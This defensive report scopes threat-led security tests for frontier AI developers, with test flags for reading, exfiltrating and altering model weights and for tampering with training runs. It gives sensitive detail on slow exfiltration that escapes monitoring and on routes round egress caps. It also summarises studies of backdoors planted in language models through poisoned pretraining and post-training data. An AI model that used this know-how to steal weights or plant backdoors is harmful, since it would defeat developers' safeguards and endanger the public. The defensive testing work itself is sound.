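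**Day-to-day importance** is a reasonable criterion for a developer, but it could lead the developer to underrate custody of the model weights, which gets little attention as long as the weights are secure. Research may also come to rate higher on this criterion. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as AI systems come close to automating AI research, developers will increasingly get more value from using models internally than from selling access to them. The systems that serve models to a developer's own staff would then also be part of its research function.

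This could happen between tests if developers tested only every three years or so, as banks do. Anthropic (2026) writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its scaling policy gives two signs that AI research has reached this point: either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled, probably because of automation. A developer that saw either sign would have good reason to revise its test scope early.

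Threat intelligence carries over to AI developers, although a developer may have to commission more of it than a bank, whose intelligence provider can build on a threat landscape supplied by the authorities. Thiergart and colleagues point out that hostile states have strong incentives to acquire models that can automate research, or to prevent rivals from acquiring them. The first motive suggests that they would target custody and research, and the second that they would target training.

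Geographical location does not help an AI developer decide which of its functions are critical. A bank's location helps to show which national markets would suffer if a function stopped. But stolen model weights can do harm anywhere, so the country where a developer stores them has little bearing on whether safeguarding them is a critical function. Location becomes useful later, when the developer lists particular buildings and machines.

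Serving scores highest on the criteria that concern disruption, so a developer that added up the ratings might rank it well above custody. That would repeat the original mistake, because several of the criteria assume that the danger is a function stopping. A high rating for public harm should be enough on its own to put a function in scope. The case for including research is the weakest, since a stolen technique harms the public only after someone builds a model with it. But four functions are well within the ECB's suggested maximum of ten, so a developer would have little reason to leave research out.

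### Which assets existing texts name

AI developers and security specialists have already published lists of what they want to protect. The fullest is in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which they wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, governments and data-centre companies. Their standard is meant to withstand the most capable states. Its critical assets are:

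- "covered models", which are those capable enough for the developer to decide that they need SL5 protection
- AI research and software that could help an adversary to develop comparable capabilities
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant hidden behaviour in it
- outputs, which an attacker could use to imitate a model or work out how it was built

The draft aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all four, but it gives theft some priority. Its requirements for buildings depend on whether the developer is mainly worried about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, stolen algorithms and AI systems acting on their own. The draft is version 0.1, and the Task Force expects to revise it considerably. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information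 security officer, but being listed does not mean that they endorse the contents.

OpenAI's framework lists model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets, but not research techniques. Its specific protections mostly cover "unreleased" weights, which presumably means weights that the public cannot download, including those of models that customers use online. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet the baseline requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code, so this emphasis probably comes from those requirements.

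OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May and described its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model can therefore be dangerous enough to need protection before release, which supports treating training and custody as functions in their own right. In August 2026 eWeek reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

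Anthropic's scaling policy, whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, singles out the theft and modification of model weights. Its recommendations for the most capable models also cover malicious employees with the highest levels of access. The roadmap is wider in scope, defining security as preventing the "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of models. It sets a target of July 2027 for a broad set of improvements to protect model weights and training.

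Anthropic treated training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, as sensitive in its non-binding security plans from October 2024. It also planned for staff to monitor access to model weights and other high-value intellectual property. The plans are included in the online history of its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026).

| Source | Version or date | Assets named |
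|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Covered models, AI research and software, inputs, outputs |
| OpenAI, governance framework | May 2026 | Model weights, training data, customer data |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Model weights |
| Anthropic, roadmap | Goals as of May 2026 | Model weights, model training |
| Anthropic, earlier security plans | October 2024 | Model weights, training techniques, hyperparameters, other high-value intellectual property |

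Model weights appear in every row, but none of these lists includes the service that customers use. The network in the SL5 draft supports development, training and internal use. It has no outside connections, so a model running there could not answer requests from the internet. A developer that based its test scope on the SL5 list alone might not learn whether an intruder could shut down its main product.

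### Starting from functions or from assets

These lists all start from assets, an approach security specialists often call crown-jewels analysis, whereas the banks' method starts from functions. The phrase "crown jewels" can hide this difference because RAND uses it for model weights before any analysis begins, while DNB uses it for the flags that come at the end.

Shared dependencies are easier to find by starting from functions than from assets, because a shared system appears under every function it supports. At an AI developer, the system that checks employees' logins might support the custody, training and serving of models, as well as research. It contains no model weights or secret techniques, so it could easily be left off a list of valuable assets. But an intruder who controlled it could potentially copy a model, corrupt a training run or lock out the staff who keep the service running.

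Developers could reduce such dependencies by putting their most sensitive work on isolated networks, as the SL5 draft proposes. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that early discussions have left it sceptical that this is feasible within the next one or two years. If Anthropic is right, developers' functions will keep sharing systems for some time, and a test's scope will need to show which systems they share.

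Starting from assets works better for theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, whichever function it belongs to. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the systems that need direct access to weights include those for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into how models work internally. A team that started from the weights would trace them to every machine that held a copy. If it started from functions instead, it might list the main weight store under custody and overlook a copy that researchers were studying.

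People tend to fill an asset list with things worth stealing, but a saboteur may be more interested in something ordinary, such as a program that filters public web pages before training. The SL5 draft partly avoids this problem by listing inputs, which shows that an asset list can include things worth altering. An asset list is still a poor way to find causes of an outage, since almost any neglected system can cause one.

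A developer could use the functions to build the scope and the assets to check it. It would first list the systems that support custody, training, serving and research. For each valuable asset, it would then trace where copies exist and who can read or change them. If this revealed a system missing from the scope, such as a researcher's server with a copy of the weights, the developer would add it under the function it supports, and the system would then qualify for a flag.

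## Flags for stored model weights

Before a developer can set a flag for a model's weights, it has to find out where those weights are stored. There may be many copies, and the developer may protect some much better than others.

### Where the weights are

The first two columns of the table follow RAND's list of five environments in which a developer has to protect a model. The third gives examples of copies that a developer might find in each environment.

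| Environment | What happens there | Copies to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer produces the model | Checkpoints, the finished weights, backups |
| Research | Staff fine-tune or study large trained models | Fine-tuned versions, temporary copies |
| Internal deployment | The developer runs the model for its own use | Models that customers cannot use yet |
| Public API deployment | Customers send requests over the internet, and some fine-tune the model | A copy in each data centre, compressed versions, customers' fine-tuned versions |
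| On-premises deployment | A separate organisation runs the model independently | That organisation's copy and its backups |

An API (application programming interface) lets customers' software use the model. The machines that run the model for customers also hold its weights in memory while they work, so an intruder on those machines may not need the stored file to get them.

RAND treats extra, less secure copies of model weights as a separate route of attack. Some are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copies, but the security team may not know about them or may have neglected them. Others are leftovers, such as old checkpoints or a copy a researcher meant to delete. RAND cites precedents from outside AI. Attackers obtained Uber's user data from backups kept in a less secure environment, and a thief stole a US government employee's laptop containing personal data on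 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel.

The copies differ in value. An early checkpoint may be much weaker than the finished model, while one from the last days of training may be almost as good. A compressed version stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes it smaller and easier to steal. According to RAND, versions with only 4 bits per weight still perform decently.

RAND's controls on copying become stricter at each level. At SL2, a developer keeps weights only on servers and either prevents untracked copies or searches for them regularly. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places and lets no more than 20 people make copies. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but that this would probably become less common. A developer that let researchers store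 weights this way would not meet SL2.

If the only flag is on the main store, the test won't show whether attackers could reach a checkpoint on a research server. The ECB's rule of at least one flag per system would prevent this if the research server was in scope. A developer with dozens of stores could group those with the same protection and test one from each group, including the least protected store. It could also ask testers to report any real copy of the weights that was missing from its list, without opening the file.

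Testing copies of the weights on another organisation's premises requires that organisation's consent. Under Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), outside partners must have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including penetration testing. A partner that already accepts penetration testing may be more willing to agree to a threat-led test.

### Three flags and the evidence for them

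A developer cannot take its definitions from existing data-centre standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that these standards do not define model weights and checkpoints as critical data. They also lack a common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with checkpoints. The law firm Wiley reported in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST, the US standards body, had released a first public draft of its analysis and recommendations on the subject.

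The three flags below are constructed from the ECB's rules for flags and the security measures in RAND's report. They do not come from a published scope.

| Flag | Security aspect | What the testers must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Confidentiality | Obtain readable weights from a protected store | Secret codes from several places in a harmless substitute file |
| Transfer | Confidentiality | Send data from the store to an outside machine at an agreed rate, for an agreed time, without the defenders noticing | The outside machine's record of what arrived and when, and the defenders' own records |
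| Alteration | Integrity | Change a stored file and keep the change in place past the next integrity check | The file's contents before and after, and the result of the check |

Developers encrypt stored weights, so testers who copy a file without its key have only meaningless data. To prove they can read the weights, testers have to produce something visible only after decryption. The control team could hide random codes throughout the file and ask the testers to report several of them. Codes from only the first few lines would not be enough, because some systems might let a user see a file's description but not its contents.

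**Transfer.** Reading and transfer should be separate flags because a researcher might be able to read weights on a secure machine but have no way to get them out. Separate flags also help when testers cannot break into the store. The control team can give them access as a leg-up, and the transfer flag is still a fair test even though they can no longer earn the reading flag unaided. RAND recommends a similar exercise at SL4, in which a team starts on the server that holds the weights and searches for ways to get information out.

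The scope also has to define "without the defenders noticing". One workable rule is that the defenders count as having noticed once a person starts to investigate the transfer or a security system blocks it. If an automatic alert went off and nobody read it, the testers would still reach the flag, but their report should mention the alert because the developer would need to fix a different problem than if no alert had gone off.

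**Alteration.** Testers should not change the weights of a model in use. Nobody can reliably predict what a changed model will do, and customers might receive its answers. European rules also forbid uncontrolled changes to a tested firm's systems. The control team could instead register a dummy model in the same store, under the same integrity checks, and let the testers change one agreed value in its file.

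Such checks usually rely on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash will almost certainly no longer match the one on record. An intruder who can also replace the recorded hash can hide the change, so the testers should be free to try that on the dummy's record. For SL3, RAND recommends frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a secure, read-only reference copy called a gold image. It says developers could extend the method to protect the integrity of the whole system.

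The alteration flag would show whether an intruder could change a finished model without anyone noticing. It would not show whether the intruder could make a useful change, such as planting hidden behaviour, which takes more skill. It would also show little about tampering during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no finished version to compare them with.

### Using a stand-in file

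For the reading and transfer flags, testers can use a harmless stand-in file that the developer stores and protects like real weights. They can decrypt it and send it to an outside machine without exposing any of the developer's secrets. This is like planting an invented customer record in a bank's database.

RAND describes a related practice called a honeypot, in which the developer sets a trap for intruders by putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to. An alarm goes off if anyone opens the copy. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought honeypots were ineffective. A stand-in should not be poorly secured, which would make the theft too easy, or have a special alarm, which would make the defenders look too good.

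The test result applies to the real weights only if the stand-in matches them in these respects:

- **Location:** The stand-in has to be in the same store and on the same network as the weights it represents. A stand-in for a researcher's copy belongs on a research server.
- **Size:** A 1 GB file could leave in seconds without attracting attention. If the developer splits its real weights into many files, it should split the stand-in in the same way.
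- **Encryption:** The developer should use the same method and keep the key in the same kind of system.
- **Permissions:** The same people should have access, under the same rules. At Anthropic, according to its 2025 report, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. If a stand-in did not require all this, testers could reach it more easily than a thief could reach the real weights.
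- **Monitoring:** Any tool that watches for the names or contents of real weight files should watch for the stand-in too.

Staff and machines routinely open real weights for legitimate reasons, so a thief's access can go unnoticed. But if nobody else uses the stand-in, the testers' first attempt to open it may look suspicious. The control team could have a few machines load it on a regular schedule.

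The defenders must not know which file is the stand-in. A new file of this size might attract questions, so the control team could register it as an experimental model with an ordinary code name. The team would need help from at least one person with permission to add models to the store, and that person would have to keep the secret.

The stand-in could contain random numbers in the format of a real model. It could also be a model that anyone can download, which would let the testers show that their stolen copy runs. However, a monitoring tool might recognise a public model and ignore it.

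Using a stand-in for the weights still leaves some risks. Testers who reach it have probably reached real weights too, so their contract should forbid them from opening or copying anything else in the store. The intrusion might also leave an opening for a real attacker, which the testers would need to close afterwards.

### How long a theft would take

Model weights are unusual among secrets because they are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls them "uniquely defensible", partly because such large files are hard to move secretly over a network.

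Take a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in two bytes. The file is two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). The time needed to steal it is its size divided by the speed of the transfer:

- A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 million bytes a second, so the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
- At 1 megabyte (MB) per second, it takes two million seconds, or about 23 days.
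- To finish within a 12-week test, which lasts about 7.26 million seconds, the testers need an average of about 275 kilobytes (KB) per second.

A thief might not need all 2 TB. A 4-bit version of the same model uses half a byte per weight, or 500 gigabytes (GB) in total. RAND adds that many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides part of the model into specialised sections, and that stealing as little as a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size, or 200 GB for the hypothetical model.

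| | Full model, 2 TB | 4-bit version, 500 GB | RAND's cautious assumption, 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| Time at 1 MB per second | 23 days | 5.8 days | 2.3 days |
| Speed needed to finish in 12 weeks | 275 KB per second | 69 KB per second | 28 KB per second |
| Speed needed to finish in a year | 63 KB per second | 16 KB per second | 6 KB per second |

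The last row matters because real attackers do not have to stop after 12 weeks. RAND's OC4 attackers, for instance, can spend a year on one operation. In that time, they could steal 200 GB at about 6 KB per second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

### Why the flag should be a rate

If the transfer flag required testers to steal the whole file, the result would depend too much on when they reached the file. Testers with two weeks left would need to send about 1.7 MB every second to take all 2 TB. A real thief could take longer and send the data more slowly, attracting less attention. The testers would have to make a conspicuous transfer or miss the flag, and either way the developer would learn little about a patient attacker.

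A better flag is a transfer rate that the testers sustain without the defenders noticing. For the hypothetical model, it could read: "Send data from the stand-in file to the agreed outside machine at an average of at least 28 KB per second for 14 days, without the defenders investigating or blocking the transfer." The testers would move about 34 GB in that time. If they could continue at that rate, they would have 200 GB in 12 weeks.

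A transfer that goes unnoticed for two weeks might still be detected within twelve, because some monitoring tools add up traffic over a day, a week or a month and raise an alarm when the total is too high. A 14-day transfer is long enough to test a weekly total but not a monthly one. The control team should therefore find out the longest period over which the developer's tools add up traffic, and make the test transfer last longer than that.

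Testers should also report the highest transfer speed they sustained, even if they missed the flag. At 10 KB per second, for example, a thief would need about 230 days to take 200 GB. The developer could then decide whether its defenders would be likely to find an intruder in that time.

### Weight enclaves and limits on outgoing data

Because its models are large, a developer can make them slower to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Thiergart and colleagues build their draft SL5 standard around this idea. They would keep the most sensitive models in weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only software that the developer had tested and digitally signed.

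Hardware at the edge of the enclave would cap the speed of outgoing data. The cap is meant to prevent theft even if an intruder has defeated the other defences unnoticed. Data too large to send under the cap would have to leave on encrypted physical media. The cap could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites need to exchange large amounts of data.

The method works only if the model is much larger than the data that must leave the enclave for legitimate reasons. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce that data, such as removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. They list how low the cap should be as an open question.

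RAND does suggest figures, although it says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. The table applies them to the 2 TB model.

| Level | RAND's example limit | What it covers | Time to remove 2 TB | Time to remove 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 1% of the weights' size a year | Secure environments where staff run their own code on the weights | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4 | 5% of the weights' size a year | All continuous connections out of the protected area | 20 years | 2 years |
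| SL5 | 50 GB a month | Everything leaving the isolated network, in any form | 3.3 years | 4 months |

The SL5 figure looks generous beside the others because it includes documents and disks that people carry out. Several people have to review and approve each removal, and an SL5 developer would also keep the SL4 limit on its connections. RAND advises calculating limits from the smaller, useful size of a model, which would make the hypothetical model's SL3 and SL4 limits at least ten times stricter.

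RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. An intruder who controlled every account could take 50 GB a month, or 200 GB in four months. Testers should therefore be allowed to split a transfer across several accounts, to check whether the developer limits the combined total as well as each researcher's share.

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The type of work probably explains part of the disagreement. A very low cap is practical for a store that rarely sends anything out, but not for a public service. A model that sends its customers a million tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, produces 4 MB of text a second, and a stream that size could carry 2 TB in less than six days.

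### What Anthropic has published about its limits

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had introduced a version of this control, "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its weights. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, singles them out from more than 100 security controls as more specific to protecting model weights. Neither the report nor the announcement gives the maximum transfer speed, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

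Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before someone noticed. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect attacks. It thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

The controls were part of a security standard meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and some insiders, but not state attackers who specifically target Anthropic. Imitating an OC3 attacker would therefore be a fair test of the standard, while imitating an OC4 attacker would go beyond what Anthropic said it could withstand.

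The limits may be stricter now. Anthropic's more recent risk reports cover weight security. A commentary on one of them, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks as the main reason for changes throughout that report, including in its appendix on weight security.

### What each flag would show about a limit

The reading flag would not test a limit on outgoing data. Testers who reached it would show that the developer's other defences could fail, which is the situation the limit exists for. If they did not reach it, the developer would still not know whether the limit worked. This is another reason to let stuck testers start from inside the store.

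The transfer flag tests the limit directly, but the standard for success depends on the design. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to slow a thief down until someone noticed, so a long, unnoticed transfer would show that the control had failed. The cap in the SL5 draft is supposed to work even when nobody notices, so for that kind of enclave, the highest speed the testers reached matters more than whether they were detected. If they stayed below the cap and the defenders missed them, the developer would need better monitoring, but the cap would have worked.

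To exceed the cap on data leaving the data centre, testers would have to find a way around it. IAPS lists three ways for weights to leave: the main network, the separate network administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels, or hidden means of sending data. A developer might limit the main network but forget to limit the management network. It might also have granted exceptions. Anthropic's plans in 2025 included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The scope should let testers try every network route they can find, not only the one where the developer expects a theft.

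If the testers failed to exceed the cap, the developer would have evidence only about the routes they tried. Twelve weeks may be too short to find a covert channel that a state agency could build over several years. The result would also be weak evidence about physical theft, because a limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a disk out. A developer that moves weights on physical media could add a separate flag, which testers would capture by getting the stand-in approved for removal under a false pretext.

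The alteration flag would not test the limit on outgoing data, since an intruder who wants to change a model has to send data in, not out. The change might be only a few bytes. A developer with an excellent limit could still end up running an altered model, so it needs to test its integrity checks separately.

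## Flags for training clusters

A training run can last for weeks or months and depends on many systems, any of which an intruder could use to spoil the result. An intruder can steal checkpoints like any other copy of the weights, but the main concern in a training cluster is integrity. An intruder could alter the model during training, and the developer may release it before anyone notices.

Developers may underinvest in preventing such tampering. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors for use in wartime. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input, called a trigger, sets off. These backdoors do not hurt the company's profits until the state uses them.

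### The training chain

A training run can be described as a chain of five links. The table draws partly on *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the draft NIST published in July.

| Link | What it does | What an intruder could change or stop | Security aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Collects, filters and prepares the training data | Add poisoned documents, or cut off data the run needs | Integrity, availability |
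| Training code | Sets how the model learns, including what it gets rewarded for | Alter a setting, or hide malicious code in a software package the run uses | Integrity |
| Job scheduler | Assigns work to machines | Cancel a run, or start it with the wrong configuration | Availability, integrity |
| Accelerators | Do the calculations on specialised AI chips | Corrupt results, replace the chips' built-in software, or switch machines off | Integrity, availability |
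| Checkpoints | Save the model's state so that a run can resume after a fault | Delete them, or substitute a file that the run did not write | Availability, integrity, authenticity |

Some of these attacks have precedents. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for training models, with a malicious software package called torchtriton.

Staff could also easily mistake sabotage for an ordinary hardware fault, because such faults are common. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. Some defective chips return wrong answers without reporting an error.

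### Five flags for a run

The five flags below are constructions that apply the ECB's rules to the links in the chain.

| Flag | Security aspect | What the testers must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Integrity | Get a harmless marked document into the data staged for a run | The control team finds the document's secret code in the approved dataset |
| Code | Integrity | Get a harmless change into the training code or configuration without genuine approval | The approval records, and a hash of the code that a job loaded |
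| Halt | Availability | Show that they could stop a run, without stopping it | The scheduler's record of their rights, and a dummy job that they cancelled using the same rights |
| Accelerator | Integrity | Make an accelerator run harmless code that the developer has not signed | The chip's record of what it ran |
| Checkpoint | Integrity, authenticity | Alter one agreed value in a checkpoint and have a run resume from it | The file's hash before and after, and the run's log |

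All five are proxies, because the testers stop short of the act that would do the damage.

### A marker in the training data

For the data flag, the control team could write an ordinary-looking document that contains a random code. The testers would try to place the document in the store that a training run reads its data from, and the control team would remove it before training began.

The result depends on where the document enters. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires developers to receive all outside data in a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools screen the data for poisoning and other content designed to attack AI models, and only data that passes can move inside. Staff review all the data the tools quarantine, or a sample large enough to show whether the tools work. Developers also record which version of a tool screened which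 data, so they can rescan it when the tools improve.

Testers can send a marker in with the outside data to test this screening process, or write one directly into the approved dataset to test who can change data after screening. The scope should include both routes, because even strong screening does not stop an intruder who can bypass it.

An inert marker is a poor test of the screening tools, since it contains nothing they should catch. To test them, the control team would need a sample that resembles real poison, placed in a batch that no run will use. The testers should not publish the sample on the web, where other developers might collect it. Even a good result would be little evidence that the tools could catch a skilled attacker's poison. Thiergart and colleagues write that robust detection of adversarial content "remains an open research problem" and that the best available defences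 are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Getting one document into the training data does not show that an attacker could plant a working backdoor in the model, but a simple backdoor needs surprisingly few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

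Training on 250 poisoned documents taught models of every size to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, so adding more clean data did not dilute the attack as one might expect.

The experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened with further training on clean data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

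A more harmful backdoor seems to require much more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The researchers then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer.

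The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest did so on 13.1%. A trigger made of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. That figure fell to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, in an experiment the researchers ran only once.

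Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%. A developer therefore cannot rely on a capability test at the end of a training run to show that nobody tampered with the data.

An outsider would also have to get the poison into the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of sampled pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% chance per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. An intruder who could write to the approved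 dataset would need to add only the 250 documents.

It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues, whose poison made models favour one company over another, found that larger models kept less of the effect after post-training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, and the largest kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours, which may explain why their results differ. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, and nobody has published how many documents it would take to plant a dangerous backdoor in one.

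Post-training data may be an easier target because the datasets are smaller. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports tests on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using a set of 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of them (2%) was enough to make a trigger defeat the refusals more than 90% of the time. A developer should therefore set a separate data flag for its post-training store.

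Some saboteurs might only want to make the model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how corrupted training data affects a model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text badly. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed the formula *Cε^a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the stage of training. Both *C* and *a* rose with model size. The paper used larger poisoned shares than backdoor research usually does, so this kind of sabotage may be easier to notice.

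These findings suggest asking the testers to insert 250 marked documents instead of one, since an alert on bulk changes might stop the larger number. Reaching that flag would show that an intruder could deliver enough poison for the simplest known backdoor, but not that the poison would work on the developer's model.

### Changing the code and stopping a run

For the code flag, the harmless change could be a comment containing a random code, or a setting that no program reads. The flag tests whether two controls work, both recommended in OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security organisation: having different people write, review and deploy changes to reward functions and similar settings, and checking what is running against the approved version.

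"Without genuine approval" needs a definition. The testers reach the flag if they take over a reviewer's account and approve their own change, but not if a reviewer reads the change and honestly approves it, because accepting a harmless comment is not a security failure. The flag therefore does not test whether a reviewer would spot real sabotage, which might look like a reasonable adjustment to a setting.

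A change to the configuration could also make a training run use different data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes an insider who adds untracked training data to give future models a secret loyalty. The control team should therefore compare the files a job actually read with the approved list, because searching only the approved dataset would miss data from anywhere else.

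There are at least two ways to stop a run. One is to cancel it through the job scheduler. Another is to use the management controllers, small processors that let administrators restart servers remotely and update their built-in software, even when a server's operating system isn't working. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) warns in its gap analysis that an intruder who compromises this management layer could affect a whole cluster, and recommends giving it the highest level of protection.

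The testers could reach the halt flag through the scheduler by showing that their account has permission to cancel the real run, then canceling a dummy job with the same protections. They could reach it through the management controllers by restarting one spare server. Neither test would show how much damage a real halt would do. A run can usually resume from its last checkpoint, so an attacker who also deleted the checkpoints would cause a much longer delay.

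### Accelerators, checkpoints and the gaps in existing standards

The SL5 draft sets strict requirements for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. Each chip must:

- prove its identity and configuration to other machines, a process called attestation
- prevent the computer that hosts it from reading its protected memory
- encrypt data travelling to other chips
- accept only built-in software that the manufacturer has signed, and run only signed code
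- resist physical tampering

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, partly to check that the chips reject unsigned software. The accelerator flag would repeat this check on machines already in use. Current chips do not meet all the requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends partly on the host computer's processor. If a developer already knows that its chips cannot reject unsigned code, testers could spend their time on the management controllers instead of proving it.

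Existing standards offer little help in setting these flags. FAI compared widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models for a single owner. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most of a training cluster's traffic passes between accelerators, where there are no equivalent inspection points. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may not be able to handle the volume. The standards also do too little to protect the integrity of checkpoints.

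A developer could therefore comply with all of these standards and still have no control that would stop testers from reaching the checkpoint flag. FAI suggests adapting an existing standard to AI training and treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. NIST's draft addresses some of the same problems but leaves physical infrastructure, such as power and cooling, to separate work. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres still lack established standards.

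Each checkpoint is a fixed file, so the system can record its hash when saving it and check the hash before loading it. The checkpoint flag tests whether an intruder can defeat that check. It does not cover an intruder who alters the weights in the accelerators' memory between two checkpoints. The next checkpoint would contain the altered weights and still pass the hash check.

### Live, parallel and replica tests

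An accident during a live training run could be expensive. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each, or $200,000 an hour together. If a test crashes the run, and the developer loses the hour of work since the last checkpoint and needs two more hours to fix the crash, the accident wastes $600,000. A corrupted checkpoint could cost much more, because every later checkpoint would build on it. If the developer discovered the problem after ten days and had to restart from a checkpoint saved before the test, it would lose $48 million of computing.

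If the finished model behaved strangely, the developer would also have to work out whether the testers, a real intruder, a faulty chip or an ordinary training problem had caused it. Detailed records of the testers' actions would help, but would not be enough to prove that a change had no effect on the model. The safest rule is to keep anything the testers write out of the data, code and checkpoints of any model the developer intends to use.

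A developer can reduce these risks by choosing where to test:

| Setting | What the testers can safely do | What the test loses in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Live run | Show that they have the right to halt it | They cannot change or stop anything, so the effects of an attack remain unknown |
| Short parallel run on the same cluster | Plant markers, change code and alter checkpoints | Staff may watch it less closely than the main run, and it is too small and brief to show how a long run would fail |
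| Replica on separate machines | Halt runs, corrupt data and load unsigned software | It may lack the real cluster's mistakes, forgotten accounts, scale and unsuspecting defenders |

The parallel run is the best setting for the data, code and checkpoint flags. It could train a small model that the developer deletes afterwards. The parallel run would have to use the same scheduler, code repository, type of storage and approval rules as the main run for the result to apply there. The two runs would still share equipment, so the control team would need to limit the testers' use of network capacity and storage. The developer would also need the owner's permission if it rented the cluster.

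A replica cannot replace the live parts of the test, but it is better for attacks on the chips' built-in software, because these attacks could leave a machine unusable. Nevo proposes that a US government agency maintain specialised testbeds for attacks on AI hardware, which could spare each developer the cost of building its own.

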